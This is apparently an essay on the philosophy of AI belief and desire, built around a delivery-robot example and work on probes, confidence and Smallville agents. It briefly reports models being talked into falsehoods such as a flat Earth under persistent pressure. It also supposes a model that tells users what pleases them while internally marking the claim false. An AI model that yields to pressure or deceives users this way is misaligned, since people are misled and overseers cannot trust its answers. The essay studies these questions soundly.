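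If a language model writes its proof in Lean, this doubt disappears. Lean checks every step of the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether the model's chain of thought was faithful, or whether the idea came from a heuristic or a guess. People still have to check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because a faultless proof can prove the wrong statement.

Language models may also be producing new mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues take such reports as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training examples, though they call the solution "claimed".

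Confidence in such a result should depend on how it has been checked. If Lean has accepted the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the conclusion follows from the axioms. If the theorem is also new, the model cannot have copied the proof from its training data. Mathematicians still need to examine a result supported only by a written argument, however convincing it looks.

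## Believing that something is so

The proof checker Lean gives the same result whether a proof's premises are true or false. A person who argues from the premise that the bridge is closed usually believes it, so she also takes the other road, warns the customer and tells a colleague, and she changes her mind if she sees cars crossing.

The memory cell described earlier can represent the bridge even if its only effect is to turn the robot's wheels. A belief has a wider and more stable role. It combines with other beliefs to produce new conclusions, and with the believer's desires to produce actions. Philosophers disagree about how much of this role a machine must fill to believe anything, and about whether it matters what fills the role.

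### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs. In his view, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right, and its goal is for the room to be all right.

The thermostat's state seems to represent the temperature, and it can be wrong, for example when somebody puts a lamp under the sensor. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose it because a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful with complicated machines. An engineer who is told "The robot took the valley road because it thought the bridge was closed" knows to check the camera, even if she has never seen the robot's code.

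On this account, the word "belief" covers too much. A thermostat that registers "too cold" can switch on the heating, but it cannot conclude that somebody has left a window open. If that is enough for belief, saying that a language model has beliefs tells us little about it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers the same worry about chess computers, which people can predict quite well by supposing that they want to win. He replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject that people write about and can combine to produce new ideas. He recommends treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. This seems right for a thermostat, which would be close to zero on nearly all of them.

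### Three theories and a road sign

Suppose the delivery robot's camera detects a sign reading "bridge closed", and the robot turns towards the valley. Theories of belief differ on whether the robot now believes that the bridge is closed.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, thought such explanations succeed because they pick out real patterns in the system's behaviour. He would probably say the robot has the belief, as long as the same sort of explanation kept working on other mornings. Donald Davidson had a stricter view, that interpreters can make sense of a creature's beliefs only if most of them are true and they largely fit together, so a single reaction to a sign would not be enough.

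Dispositionalists identify a belief with a tendency to behave in certain ways. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Turning off serves a desire for a quick delivery only if the bridge is closed, so the robot acts the way someone who believed the bridge was closed would.

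But one turn is weak evidence. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief, so the turn would also fit a robot that believed the bridge was open and wanted to be late, or one that wanted to be quick and thought the bridge was probably open, but not likely enough to risk it. More choices can narrow down the explanations. If roadworks lengthened the valley trip to 25 minutes, a robot that wanted to be quick would avoid the bridge only if it gave "open" a probability below 25%. Decision theorists have long used patterns of choice like this to work out people's degrees of belief.

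Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a robot believes the bridge is closed only if it has an internal state that represents the bridge as closed and has the right causes and effects. For Fodor, the state must also have parts that the system can recombine, so that a robot able to think that the bridge is closed and the tunnel is open could also think that the bridge is open and the tunnel is closed. Dretske ties what a state represents to the information it carried while the system was learning. On his view, a robot that learned over many mornings what the sign meant is a better candidate for belief than one whose programmer typed in a rule.

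These theories differ most sharply over a robot that has a separate reflex for every situation. One reflex turns the wheels at the sign and another sends the customer a later arrival time, without any shared record that the bridge is closed. If the reflexes covered everything, the robot would have the same dispositions as one with such a record. It would therefore count as a believer under Stalnaker's definition but not under Fodor's. In practice the reflexes would not cover everything, and a robot that read the sign, turned off the road and then promised delivery in ten minutes would not count as believing the bridge was closed under either definition.

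Under interpretationism, language agents are good candidates for having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein say it is natural to explain a coding agent's work by its beliefs about the current state of the program. They also point out that many agents start each session with a blank record and so build up no lasting set of beliefs. They think the question of whether a model has beliefs will be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers have complete access to the model's internal activity but only limited evidence from its behaviour.

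### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose how to identify beliefs in a language model's internal activity. Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering her bets or paying her according to how accurate her forecasts are. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that helps determine what the model writes. They set four criteria, which a marker can meet to varying degrees.

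The first criterion is accuracy. On questions that the model ought to get right, such as whether Paris is in France, the marker should usually match the truth. Believers can be wrong about a great deal, but the reason for ascribing beliefs to language models is to explain why they succeed, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones do. The criterion is also a starting point, much like Davidson's, in which an interpreter of an unknown language begins with simple questions, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later.

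Coherence requires the marker to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent marker should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

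Uniformity requires the same marker to work for cities, plants and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track truth differently in each subject, but then researchers could not use what they had learned about cities to find out what it believed about medicine.

The last criterion is use, which means that the marker affects the model's behaviour. Suppose somebody going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the marker roughly as a person uses a belief. Use is the hardest criterion to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the system's other goals, and a system that is trying to deceive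 also benefits from knowing the truth.

### Looking for truth with probes

Accuracy alone turned out to be a poor guide to whether a probe detects truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, and the probes did very well. But their data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even after some training on other negated sentences, so the probes were not detecting truth.

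Collin Burns and colleagues had instead looked for a feature of the activity that gave coherent answers to a statement and its denial, without telling the probe which was true. This method also failed when sentences were rephrased with negations. Many properties besides truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, are nearly as coherent.

Later probes do better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews this work. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that in large enough models, true and false statements separate along a line, and that a probe trained on one set of statements often works on another. They also found that shifting the model's activity along this line can change whether it calls a statement true. But the line sometimes pointed in different directions for closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated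 sentences about cities.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation. They found two directions in the activity, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Suppose, to simplify, that the general direction gives +1 for any true sentence and −1 for any false one, and that the other gives the same values for affirmative sentences but the opposite values for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might add the two values. It would get 2 for "Paris is in France" and −2 for "Penguins can fly", but 0 for both "Penguins cannot fly" (1 − 1) and "Paris is not in France" (−1 + 1), so it could not distinguish the true negated sentence from the false one. A probe that uses only the general direction avoids the problem, and Bürger's team report that this direction also works for new topics.

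So the early failures came at least partly from the probes. The evidence for accuracy is now fairly good, and the evidence for uniformity has improved. The evidence for use is still thin, because getting a model to call a statement false is much less than getting it to act as if the statement were false.

### How confident is a language model?

Belief also comes in degrees. The robot's program can store 0.47 as the probability that the bridge is open and use it to choose a road. An engineer can read that number to learn how confident the robot is, but it is unclear which number in a language model would show the model's confidence.

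*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common methods for attributing confidence to a model. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it answers "Fincher". Or they can ask whether he directed it, true or false, and look up the probability that the model gives to the word "true".

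Each method can go wrong. A stated confidence may vary from one attempt to the next, and a model could learn to give well-calibrated figures by imitating a well-calibrated person. How much repeated answers vary depends on a setting that controls the randomness in choosing each word. At the lowest setting, a model gives practically the same answer every time, however doubtful the matter is. The probability of the word "true" depends partly on the model's habits of wording, and posttraining can change it, as it did with GPT-4. If the three methods gave 75%, 95% and 60%, nobody could say which was the model's degree of belief.

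Keeling and Street conclude that scientists who ascribe degrees of confidence to models generally mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have them, though the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have them, the reported figures could be generally false, because the methods may not track them. This leaves open the possibility of measuring a model's confidence in a better way. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria suggest that a better measurement would need to find a number inside the model that obeys the laws of probability and affects what the model does.

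### When the answer depends on the wording

Language models often change their answers when somebody rephrases the question. Murray Shanahan and others have argued that this makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one goal from one point of view. This instability is also a problem for the claim that models have beliefs, on either an interpretationist or a representationalist account. Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

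Some of the failures have other explanations, and a wrong answer counts against a belief only if no better explanation is available. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few chunks of text rather than as letters, so its mistake is more a problem of perception than of reasoning. People also give inconsistent answers. Many say that Moses took two of each animal onto the Ark, although they know it was Noah.

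Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two further replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate believer. A model playing chess with somebody on Tuesday and a model writing poems on Wednesday would have different beliefs, even though both use the same weights. Shevlin similarly allows for beliefs that last only as long as a conversation, and notes that people also have short-lived beliefs, such as about where they put their glasses. But such beliefs explain much less. If rewording a question is enough to create a new believer with a different opinion, knowing what one believer thinks doesn't help predict the next.

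The other reply is that the beliefs are stable and only the answers vary. A model whose underlying goal was to please the user might tell different people different things while believing the same thing throughout. Without further evidence, this reply could be used to explain away any inconsistency as a lie, but researchers can test it with a good truth probe. The reply gains support if the internal marker stays at "false" while the model tells a user that something is true, and loses support if the marker changes along with the answer.

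### Changing one's mind

A state can also be too stable to be a belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that anyone who believes something ought to give it up given strong enough evidence against it, and that people are obliged to do only what they can. It follows that a system that cannot change a state in response to evidence does not believe what the state represents. If the robot's cell stayed stuck at "closed" even when the robot detected lorries driving over the bridge, the cell would not hold a belief.

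This seems to be a problem for language models, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn within a conversation. A model told that the bridge is closed today will recommend the valley road, and a coding agent that reads an error message will usually change its explanation of the bug. The model loses the new information when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. Goldstein and Levinstein add that Helton's argument may still apply to whatever is stored in the weights, since that does not change. A model might then have beliefs only while it is processing text, whereas people believe that Paris is in France even when asleep.

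Helton's argument requires the change to be a response to evidence, but models also change their answers under pressure alone. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) studied this with claims that much other knowledge depends on. Without offering any evidence, they tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that 2 + 2 = 5, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was fake and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Over 20 turns, they appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and used the model's own concessions against it.

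All eight models from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model declared the Earth flat after a user asked it to be "vulnerable" and stop hiding behind its training data. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often resisted appeals to friendship better, but they too gave way, mostly to sceptical arguments. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of their training, and later dropped the claim itself. When they gave way, no model admitted that it could not answer the argument while still insisting that the Earth is round.

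The result counts against the idea that each conversation contains one believer with steady beliefs, but the test was strict. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in even one of five conversations, and they counted suspending judgment as well as accepting the falsehood. They did not test people, who might also play along with a persistent stranger. They also did not compare these claims with less important ones, so models may still be harder to talk out of "2 + 2 = 4" than out of a shop's opening hours. Sokol and colleagues therefore conclude only that these particular claims did not behave like core beliefs under these conditions. They suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of a claim changes when it gives way, which would also show whether the model had changed its belief or only its answer.

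### Starting from the answers or from the inside

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that most of this work starts in the wrong place. They begin with the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions. For example, it says Paris when asked for the capital of France. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs. They do not rely on a theory of belief, and they point out that people find out what their friends believe without theories or brain scans.

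The argument depends on what "answers" means. A talking railway timetable gives reliable and correct replies about trains. If that counts as answering, the argument implies that the timetable has beliefs, which is the same problem the thermostat raised. If answering requires understanding the question, the sceptic will deny that anybody has observed ChatGPT answering one. Cappelen and Dever expect this charge of begging the question and spend several chapters on it. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious version, in which fluent and informed conversation is a good reason to ascribe beliefs until something defeats it. This version puts the burden of proof on the sceptic but still allows evidence about instability to count against ascribing beliefs.

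In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to explain the inner workings of AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the bridge is closed or wanting the parcel to arrive by nine. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. This is harder than finding which concepts are active in a model. Features for "bridge" and "closed" might both be active when a model processes the sentence "The bridge is not closed", so a log would need to show how the concepts are combined and whether the model believes, doubts or merely imagines the resulting proposition.

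Friedman and Duede argue that inner evidence alone could not support such a record. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Throughout a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action, covers many topics and has to be fairly coherent, so a state could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. The difference is that belief should follow the evidence, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake.

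Suppose the robot receives a doubtful report that the bridge is closed. On an ordinary day its cell stays at "open", but on a day when a late delivery would lose an important customer, the same report sets it to "closed". The robot is then accepting that the bridge is closed rather than believing it, and an investigator who read the cell only on the second day would mistake the acceptance for belief. The robot's driving would not be enough to distinguish the two either, because a robot might avoid a risky bridge when lateness mattered more, even if its belief had not changed. To distinguish acceptance from belief, an investigator has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and read the cell each time.

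## What it takes to want something

Suppose the delivery robot's memory contains the words "parcel delivered" in both its log of the morning and its list of goals, but its camera shows the parcel still in the hold. The robot ought to correct the log, because it is mistaken, and keep driving, because the goal is not mistaken but unmet.

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. They usually trace the idea to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the notes.

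In a 1987 article, Michael Smith put the idea in a form that is easier to apply to machines. He proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to last when the person perceives that it is unsatisfied, and to dispose her to bring about what she desires. A thermostat has a state of each kind. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it changes its reading to 17 but keeps its setting at 20, and runs the heating until the room reaches 20. So if desire required only the right direction of fit, thermostats would want things. Theories of desire disagree about what else it requires, if anything.

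### A disposition to bring something about

Stalnaker's definition of belief, described in the previous section, has a counterpart for desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes him as saying that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. A robot that drives to a closed bridge may still want to make a quick delivery, because that route would have been quick if the bridge had been open, as the robot believed. Smith's account is similar. The view is so popular that Timothy Schroeder, who opposes it, calls it the standard theory.

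The theory doesn't require a system to feel anything, and engineers have built software that follows it closely. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes how these programs work. A desire is a state of the world that the program aims at, and an intention is a desire it has adopted for active pursuit. Desires may conflict, but intentions must be consistent. The program updates its beliefs from its sensors, generates desires, filters out unrealistic ones, and carries out plans for the rest. Programmers usually write the plans in advance. A robot of this kind might have desires to deliver a parcel by nine and to recharge its battery, but adopt only the first as an intention because there isn't time for both.

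The terms come from Michael Bratman's philosophical account of people as planners, but calling a list "desires" doesn't make its entries desires. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about such labels in 1976. He suggested that programmers use a meaningless name like "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program did what the old name had implied. On the standard theory, the robot does fairly well on this test. If the list were renamed G0034, it would still lead the robot to deliver parcels and to change its route when its beliefs changed.

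Under the standard theory, too many things may count as having desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that related views imply that even thermometers have desires. Dennett avoids this by requiring that desires be the best explanation of what a thing does. This requirement probably excludes thermostats too, but it also makes the standard theory more demanding than Stalnaker's formula.

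The theory may also be too strict. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. If they can want sunshine, wanting doesn't require a disposition to act.

### Pleasure and seeing something as good

Strawson's creatures fit the hedonic theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. On this theory, a machine that cannot feel has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that somebody could want to do her duty and act on that desire without feeling any pleasure. The theory also risks circularity. Soaking in a hot tub and finishing a crossword feel very different, and some philosophers say both are pleasant because we desire the experiences. Anyone who accepts that account of pleasure can't also use pleasure to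 explain desire.

Another view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that to desire something is to see it as good in some way. "See" here has to mean that the thing appears good, not that the person judges it good, because a smoker can want a cigarette while judging that it would be bad to have one. On this view, the cigarette still appears good to her, somewhat as a stick in water still looks bent to somebody who knows it is straight.

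It is hard to say what would count as this appearance in a machine. The British philosopher Patrick Butlin, who has written extensively about desire in machines, began with the related question of what desires represent. His doctoral thesis argued that they represent values and do not directly instruct anyone to act, according to organism.earth's *Portrait of Patrick Butlin*. In *Directive Content* (2020), he asks what makes a representation an instruction to do something rather than a description of how valuable doing it would be.

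The robot's program might store the number −14 for the bridge road and −16 for the valley road. The −14 could be a forecast that the trip will take 14 minutes, an evaluation of the bridge road as better than the valley road, or part of an instruction to take the bridge. In such a simple machine, there may be nothing more to find out that would settle which it is.

### What the reward system treats as a reward

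Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) links desire to motivation, pleasure and reward, and argues that reward is the essential one. *In Praise of Desire*, his later book with Nomy Arpaly, holds that neither motivation nor pleasure is essential to desire, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, to desire something is for the reward system to treat it as a reward. In people and many other animals, this system relies on dopamine.

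"Reward" here doesn't mean a prize or a pleasant feeling. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire* notes that Schroeder mainly uses it as experimental psychologists do, for something that causes reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, the usual learning signal is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward that the system expects in its present situation, s. After one step it receives a reward, r, and enters a new situation, s′, with a new expectation, V(s′). The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse.

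Suppose the robot loses one point of reward for every minute it drives, and γ = 1, so that later minutes count as much as earlier ones. Having just committed itself to the bridge road, it expects −14. A message then arrives about the bridge. No time has passed, so r = 0. If the bridge is open, the robot now expects −10, and if it is closed, −30:

open: δ = 0 + (−10) − (−14) = +4

closed: δ = 0 + (−30) − (−14) = −16

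With the bridge open on 80% of mornings, the average error is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0, so the robot's expectation of −14 stays the same on average. If it had expected −20, the errors would have been +10 and −10, and the average error would have been 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6. Repeated small corrections would then have raised its expectation to around −14.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that some dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like δ. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and their activity drops if the juice then doesn't come. This makes the reward theory attractive to anyone who wants an account of desire that fits the brain. On this theory, a Weather Watcher could want sunshine, provided that sunshine drives its learning.

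The theories lead to different answers when applied to four machines. The chess program in the table searches through moves using scores its programmers wrote, and it doesn't learn. The reinforcement learning agent is still in training.

| To want something is to … | Thermostat | Chess program | Reinforcement learning agent | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be disposed to bring it about | Yes on Stalnaker's bare formula, no on Dennett's stricter test | Yes, it wants to win | Yes | Yes, it wants its stated goal |
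| be disposed to take pleasure in it | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
| see it as good | No | Doubtful, though it scores positions | Perhaps, if its learned values count as evaluations | Perhaps, if the model evaluates outcomes and does more than describe them |
| treat it as a reward in learning | No, it doesn't learn | No, it doesn't learn | Yes, if the reward system is part of the agent | Usually not, as far as its stated goal is concerned |

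The reward theory implies that the agent doesn't want to do what its user told it to do, however hard it works at it. Engineers often use reinforcement learning in posttraining, but they reward the model for answers that people like or that pass a check, not for delivering this parcel, and the model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works.

The theory has a similar problem with a reinforcement learning agent whose training has ended. It implies that the agent wants quick deliveries the day before engineers switch off learning and seems to imply that it wants nothing the day after, although it drives in exactly the same way. A person whose brain injury left her unable to learn from rewards, but who still looked for food and ate it, would surely still want to eat. Reward learning may explain how people acquire many of their desires, but not what a desire is.

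### Signal, value or goal

Even in a reinforcement learning agent, several things could count as the desire. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates them for agents that plan with a learned model of the world and can discover what is rewarding only by experience. He compares such a system to an agent with desires and a little demon that keeps editing them. If the agent gives an outcome ten points of desire and the reward signal turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever seems responsible.

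The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as blaming or crediting whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent therefore comes to desire things it can represent in its own model, such as food or friendship. These may not be what the reward function measures, and the agent generally won't be trying to get as much reward as possible.

Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a reward. Years later, she learns that signals in her brain predict it equally well. She doesn't automatically start to want those signals, because she already expected the reward. The prediction error is about zero, so the learning process changes nothing. An agent might still come to want the reward signal itself, depending on how it learns.

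For the delivery robot, the candidates are the points it loses each minute, the learned value of −14 and the goal of a quick delivery. Suppose the timer that calculates the reward breaks and always reports ten minutes, and the robot knows this. If it wanted only the reward, it would have no reason to prefer the faster road. If it still chose the faster road before any further learning, something other than the reward signal would be guiding it.

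The learned value guides the robot's choice, but it has the wrong direction of fit to be a desire. The −14 is a prediction, and the robot corrects it when trips take longer than predicted. A desire should persist when things turn out worse than predicted. The goal of a quick delivery does persist in a robot that works out how long each road will take and compares the results. That goal also explains why a new tunnel would change the robot's choice at once.

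So in a robot that plans, the goal in its model is the best candidate for a desire. A robot that has learned only two average scores has no such goal. We could say it wants to take the bridge road or it wants quick deliveries, and its behaviour on ordinary mornings would fit both descriptions. In *AI alignment and human reward* (2021), Butlin similarly distinguishes people's desires and preferences from the reward functions they also have if they learn by reinforcement.

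### A party in Smallville

A language agent's goals are much easier to find, since somebody has written them down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town of language agents. Each agent starts with a written life story that includes its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes. A language model then picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

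One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent has a desire on most leading theories. It was disposed to act in ways that would make the party a success, and it is hard to explain what its many conversations had in common without mentioning the party. The goal also meets Fodor's conditions for a desire, because it is a representation that can match or fail to match the world, it affects what the agent does, and common-sense generalisations about desires are largely true of it. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that this language is English for these agents.

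Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may not have desires on every theory. The hedonic theory excludes any agent that isn't conscious, and theories that define desire by the detailed workings of human psychology may exclude language agents too. They also doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires. Another of their papers, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, says that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs", which is enough to predict what they will do.

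Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also need to explain why characters in a novel don't have desires. A careful novelist could give her characters beliefs and goals, and work out at each point what they would do. They start with a marionette, which could behave in very complicated ways without wanting anything, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They suggest that something has its own desires only if its behaviour can be explained without referring to somebody else's mental states about that behaviour.

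This condition may exclude more than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini intend. The Smallville program in effect uses a language model to work out what a character with a certain life story would do next, much as a novelist does. If the model has beliefs about the character, those beliefs may explain everything the character does. They could reply that the model is part of the agent, as a brain is part of a person. But the same model ran every character in Smallville, which makes it more like a novelist than a brain.

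### From agency to desire

Butlin first asks whether a system is an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he starts from Dretske's view that an agent must learn to act on internal states because of what those states indicate. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, while a thermostat doesn't because it doesn't learn. But AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels pictures, seems to meet it too, though nobody would call it an agent. It learns to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicates a panda.

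According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which a system produces because it contributes to later success. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next. By contrast, suppose the delivery robot can stop at a toll office to collect a pass. Stopping takes a minute and brings no immediate benefit, but the pass opens a fast lane. The first time the robot uses the lane, the prediction error raises the value of having a pass. The next time it collects one, that higher value produces a positive error at the toll office, which raises the value of stopping there too. The robot thus learns to stop at the office because doing so gives it access to the fast lane later, and this makes it a minimal agent on Butlin's account.

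*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) adds that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment have a form of agency that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". MuZero presumably has this form of agency, since it tries out moves in a model it has learned.

Language agents are a harder case because they choose what to do by querying a language model, as Butlin notes in *The Agency in Language Agents*. The Sorbonne Université lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise his conclusions. He grants that systems like those in Smallville are sensitive to instrumental value and so are agents. But he thinks a desire requires two more things, and that present language agents probably lack at least one of them. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, which means that its way of choosing actions succeeds or fails by how well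 the actions serve the goal. It must also have acquired its goals through processes that tend to make them fit together.

### The man who turned on radios

Butlin's argument relies on an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Quinn imagines a man, Radioman, who has a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. He might even fetch a ladder to reach one on a high shelf. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to avoid silence, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. On Stalnaker's definition, he wants radios to be on. Yet he seems to have no reason to turn them on, and it is hard to see how doing so could be good for him.

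Most people agree that Radioman is missing something, but they disagree about what. Quinn thought that he fails to see any value in what he does. Smithies and Weiss emphasise that he has no disposition to feel attracted to turning radios on, and they argue that desires give us reasons only through such feelings. Reward theorists can say that a radio's being on isn't a reward for him. According to the lecture slides, Butlin thinks that the state that makes Radioman turn radios on is cut off from his other concerns. The example fits all these diagnoses, so it can't show which one is right, but it is good evidence that a disposition to act isn't enough by itself for the kind of desire that gives someone a reason.

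Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's similar distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to the action from its basic goals. That would exclude habits and perhaps addictions. But it doesn't help with strange basic goals, because an agent can reason perfectly well from them, as Radioman does when he fetches the ladder.

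Butlin's requirement of practical reasoning seems necessary, at least in a modest form. A Smallville agent might have the goal of a well-attended party and learn that nobody in town reads notices. A language model that only continues the story might still have the agent put up a notice, since people planning parties do that in stories. The goal would then affect the text without guiding the agent towards a party. An agent that used its goal in practical reasoning would call at people's houses instead. Pretraining doesn't guarantee such reasoning, because it rewards likely text rather than effective action. Later training that rewards completed tasks gives better grounds for expecting it, and researchers can test for it by changing which actions work and checking whether the agent adapts.

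It is more doubtful that Smallville's agents meet the requirement about history. According to the lecture slides, Butlin has several processes in mind: people's desires grow out of shared reward signals, frustration leads people to revise desires that conflict, activities strengthen some desires and weaken others, and people endorse or repress some of their desires on reflection. Smallville's designers fixed the agents' goals, and the agents reflect on their memories but never revise those goals.

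But a newborn baby seems to want milk before any of this has happened. Butlin could answer that the baby may have only a drive, since his *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food. He supports the distinction with a kind of experiment in which rats learn to press a lever for food while hungry. When they are no longer hungry, they keep pressing about as much, unless they have previously eaten that food on a full stomach and so could learn that it is worth less then. Without that experience, the rats' hunger changes but how much they want that particular food does not. Butlin's answer would be consistent, but it isn't how most people would describe the baby.

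Another test is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that a lightning bolt creates by chance. Swampman would head for the kitchen, weigh a coffee against being late for work, and give up the coffee if the milk had gone off. It is natural to say that he wants coffee, although he has no history. Butlin could deny this, because he suggests in his 2022 paper that only a history of learning or selection can give anything a goal. But that objection applies to all of Swampman's goals, so it doesn't show that desires need a special history of their own.

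Human desires sometimes conflict too, as when a person wants both to get up early and to stay in bed. Byrnes thinks a learning process like his demon's is bound to leave some inconsistency, so that the same plan seems attractive when somebody thinks about it in one way and unattractive in another.

Butlin's second condition therefore looks more typical of people than necessary for desire. A weaker condition fits all these cases better. Whatever its history, a desire should be able to compete with the system's other goals and give way when there is no longer a reason to pursue it. Swampman's wish for coffee meets this condition, but Radioman's disposition doesn't. A robot that kept driving after the customer had cancelled the order would look a lot like Radioman. A language agent might well stop, even if its stated goal mentions only speed, because its language model has plenty of information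 about why people deliver parcels.

The agent might not stop every time, because its response to the same line of text in a file can vary from one run to the next. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language agents have flaws that undermine their persistence and consistency, and recommends measuring these properties before, during and after deployment.

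Part of the disagreement is also about whether the word "desire" is meant to explain behaviour or to help determine what is good for someone. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that many philosophers count only "genuine" desires towards a person's welfare, so an AI system might have desires without any that matter for its own good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may be right that the party planner has a desire in the sense that explains behaviour, and Butlin may also be right that it lacks the richer kind.

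### Wanting and long tasks

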